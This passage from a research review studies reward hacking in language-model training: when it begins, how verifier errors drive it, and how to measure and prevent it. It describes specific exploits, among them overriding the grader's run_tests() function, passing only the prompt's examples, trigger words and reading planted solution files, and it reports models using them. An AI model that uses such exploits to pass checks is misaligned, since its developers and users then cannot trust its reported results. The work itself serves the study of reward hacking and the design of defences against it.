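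The data come from 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In the main loophole, the prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, `run_tests()`, but does not show its code. The model can write its own `run_tests()` that accepts any solution, and the grader will run it. In the second loophole, a program can earn full reward by handling only the examples in the prompt.

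A model's hacking rate before training did not determine when the onset came. One model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the onset. The timing also varied widely between runs from the same starting model when the researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of attempts per problem. The onset came earlier with more attempts, probably because the model had more chances to discover the exploit. It also seemed to come earlier when easy problems were placed first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because hacks compete with fewer correct answers once only hard problems remain.

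SimHack, their simulator, represents the model by three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, a hack or anything else. At each step it selects the problems that the training recipe schedules and draws attempts from the current probabilities. It compares each attempt's reward with the others on the same problem, then updates the probabilities for every problem. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of a correct answer or a hack. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

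new Δ = Δ + η · (A · Δ + b)

where η is the learning rate. A and b depend on the attempts just sampled, in a way that the simulator learns from real runs. A strengthens or weakens a shift that has already begun. b can start a new one, so rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Repeating the simulation with new random draws gives a distribution of onset times.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe. They predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation across recipes was 0.85. Predicting five real runs of a recipe from five others was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how much the onset varies by chance.

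One of the eight recipes may have been too easy to predict. Both methods had exactly zero error on it, probably because no run reached the onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The rank correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only eight recipes. Fisher's transformation, a standard method for calculating confidence intervals for correlations, converts 0.85 to 1.26, with a standard error of about 0.46. Two standard errors either side, converted back to correlations, give an interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.97. The simulator probably ranks recipes better than chance, but the data are consistent with anything from a weak to a nearly perfect ranking.

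The researchers used the simulator to choose four hand-designed problem orders. In real training, gaming began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The researchers do not report training on any hand-designed orders that the simulator rejected, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the simulator's selection and how much from the designs.

SimHack makes predictions for a whole training recipe, not for a reward alone. A loophole's onset can be early or late depending on the recipe, so a gameability score based on onset would have to be measured under a standard recipe.

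The simulator also needs reference runs on the same problems, with every hack labelled, so someone must already have trained on the reward, at least with a small model, and recognised the exploit. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Estimating the larger model's starting probabilities took about a million responses, 17 times as many as an average training run in the dataset used. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to compare many recipes.

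### What the starting model reveals

When the training recipe is fixed, the rate of gaming before training can be quite informative about gaming during training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments that secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in a story about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Responses with the word before training | Steps until half of responses used it |
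|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but rarity did not prevent it. "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of responses by step 100 and was still rising. (The three lowest rates are what one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses would give, so the order of those words is uncertain.)

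How quickly the model learned the hidden reward also depended on the rest of the task, even when the hidden reward stayed the same. In a separate set of writing tasks, the hidden word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, and after 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at it. Prime Intellect suggests that the hidden reward has the most influence when the model has little left to learn from the visible task.

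In a simplified learning problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the change in correctness during training also depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. Correctness improved throughout training when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, combine how often hacks occur with how strongly the next update will reward them. They study a developer who can run a reliable check on only some of the answers that pass a weak one, and who penalises any hacks it catches. Using the model at the start of a run, they add up the advantages that hacks would receive under a given checking plan. A positive total means the first update would favour hacks.

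The sign of the total predicted whether training would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 preregistered ones. With only 16 preregistered runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. The runs started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their responses, so the results don't show whether the method can predict a hack before training has made it common.

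### Random and persistent errors

Several studies have found that training can succeed even when the verifier makes many errors, but there is also evidence that small loopholes can come to dominate training. The main difference is whether the errors are random or persistent. A persistent error rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the model can learn to produce it, whereas a random error may not recur when the model writes the same answer again.

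Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain the tolerance of random errors using Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, so a correct answer earns 0.5 more on average. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are wrong and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their mathematical model of training, p changes at the rate

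−η · (J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and errors in the reward only slow the process. If J is zero, the model learns nothing on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the predicted change in behaviour at J = 0 in coding experiments with randomly altered rewards.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random verifier errors affect training on MBPP with an 8-billion-parameter model. With a fixed probability, they reversed all the test results for a group of attempts. Reversing a group's results also reverses its update, so at a 20% error rate the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size (0.8 − 0.2). Scores stayed within 1 percentage point of those from normal training at error rates up to 20%, although the confidence interval at 20% includes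 a loss of 2.9 points.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, which they say does not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors depend on the content of the answer, the choice of judge mattered much more. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These are single runs, and the judges also differed in error rate.

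Youden's J can change during training when errors are persistent, even if the verifier stays the same. In the earlier example, 50% of the coding model's programs are correct, 49% are failures and 1% are cheats that always pass. At first the tests accept 2% of wrong programs, so J is 0.98. If training removes the failures, the only wrong programs left are cheats, so the tests accept 100% of wrong programs and J falls to 0. If the tests had instead accepted a random 2% of wrong programs, J would have stayed at 0.98.

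In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted different errors in an exact checker for arithmetic problems and trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Planted error | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay, then nearly normal |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay, then nearly normal |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
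| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had different effects because the model learned the habits that went with each. It added "Certainly" and still mostly solved the problem, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and then made up the output.

Verifiers with lower false-positive rates at the start of training did not always produce better results. When the researchers halved the range of acceptable answers, keeping only those on one side of the correct value, the verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers. But training went worse, apparently because the verifier now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

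Egashira and colleagues found that two other quantities predicted the outcome better: how often the trigger appears before training, and its conditional advantage. For a trigger t, the conditional advantage is

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

The true advantage is how far an answer's true reward is above the average for its problem, measured in standard deviations. Suppose 20% of all answers are correct, but only 5% of those containing the trigger are. The standard deviation is 0.4, so C is about (0.05 − 0.20)/0.4, or −0.375. When triggers were frequent, performance tended to collapse if C was negative and usually stalled if C was positive. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to disappear.

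A developer could estimate both quantities from the untrained model's answers, but would need the true reward and a trigger they already suspect.

The reward errors Zhang studied were also persistent, so persistence alone does not explain why they did so little damage. They were probably less harmful because each one rewarded particular mistakes on a particular problem, so learning to exploit one did not help with the next. By contrast, writing "python" or replacing `run_tests()` works on every problem. If this explanation is right, a useful score should count how many tasks the same exploit can pass, as well as how many tasks have an exploit.

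### Obstacles to validation

The most basic obstacle is the lack of a true reward, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a complete record of the answers and rewards cannot replace it. The record can be identical whether the accepted answers are all correct or include errors, so detecting the errors requires outside information. In one of the paper's experiments, a verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct.

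Planting known exploits makes hacking much easier to count. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts text-based games in a simulated file system with planted exploits, such as a file containing the solution. Software records whether the agent uses them, so no person or model has to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does the same for 89 command-line tasks by leaving the solutions and tests in a folder called `admin`.

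How often a model uses one planted exploit may not indicate how often it would use natural exploits, or even other planted ones. In the games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28% of cases. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of cases and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. Roth and colleagues compared four models on several benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the command-line tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written task.

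The command-line benchmark also misses any exploit that the researchers did not plant, so its rates are lower bounds on the total rate of hacking. Some of the cases it counts are ambiguous. In one run without any warning against shortcuts, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The best approach at present is probably to combine planted exploits, which give exact counts, with human checks on a random sample of other accepted work.

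Scores taken before training can also miss rare exploits. If an exploit appears in a fraction f of responses, it takes about 3/f responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or nearly 1,900 for a word as rare as "Tuesday". With Zhang's 16 samples per problem, the chance of seeing an exploit that rare is only 2.5%. A training run with 100 steps of 128 responses would contain about 20 examples of it even if it never became more common.

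Zhang's own data include such misses. For each of the three models, one problem had a leakiness of zero before training, yet more than half of the programs rewarded on it during training were false positives. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these problems only one to four times in 16 attempts, so the audit covered very few passing programs.

Developers can keep auditing once training begins, in addition to using an attacker to search for exploits. In Zhang's experiment, programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 problems that had passed the first audit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, recommends measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

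A single run is weak evidence because the onset of gaming varies so much, and repeated runs are expensive. Small models reduce the cost. One of the hidden-word experiments took 30 minutes and cost $0.64. SimHack's predictions also carried over from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion. But a small model cannot use exploits that require skills it lacks, so someone still has to check the results on larger models.

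A score may also stop predicting gaming once designers optimise for it. Kim and colleagues warned of this for benchmarks tuned to match their overoptimisation measure, and Li and colleagues found a possible example. One of their rules for choosing which answers to check gave hacks a lower total advantage at the starting state than their simpler rule did, but it performed worse in training. The sign of the total was therefore informative, but its size did not rank the methods.

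Repairs to a reward can have a similar problem. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which should have blocked the hidden word "silver", the model adopted the word faster because the visible task had become harder. The best protection is to hide some attackers and exploits from the designers, and to train on repaired rewards again before trusting their new scores.

### A study that would settle the question

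A decisive study would vary only the reward and keep the rest of the training recipe fixed. Researchers could prepare about 30 rewards for one set of coding problems, including ordinary test suites of different strengths, suites with planted loopholes, and language-model judges. Before training, they would publish each reward's gameability scores, such as its attack success rate at a stated budget and its error rate on the starting model's answers. They would also publish two simple predictions, one based on the initial hacking rate and one on task difficulty. A more elaborate metric would be worth using only if it predicted gaming better than these two.

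Researchers would then train five models on each reward and, as a control, five on the strongest checker available. Hidden tests and human reviewers would grade a random sample of accepted work at the start, middle and end of each run. The researchers would then check how well the scores taken before training predict when hacking begins and how much true performance is lost compared with the control.

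This would take 155 runs, or about 7,600 GPU-hours at SimHack's 49 GPU-hours per run. That is less than the 9,000 GPU-hours Deng and colleagues used to build their dataset. With 30 rewards, a rank correlation of 0.85 would have an interval of about 0.70 to 0.93.

In a second round, designers would use the scores to fix the rewards, and the researchers would train on the new versions. If the scores improved but the training results did not, the metric would be unsuitable as a target. Finally, the researchers would repeat part of the study with a frontier model. AI companies are best placed to do this, because some already keep production environments they know are hackable, like the 80 Anthropic used to train Hacker-Opus.
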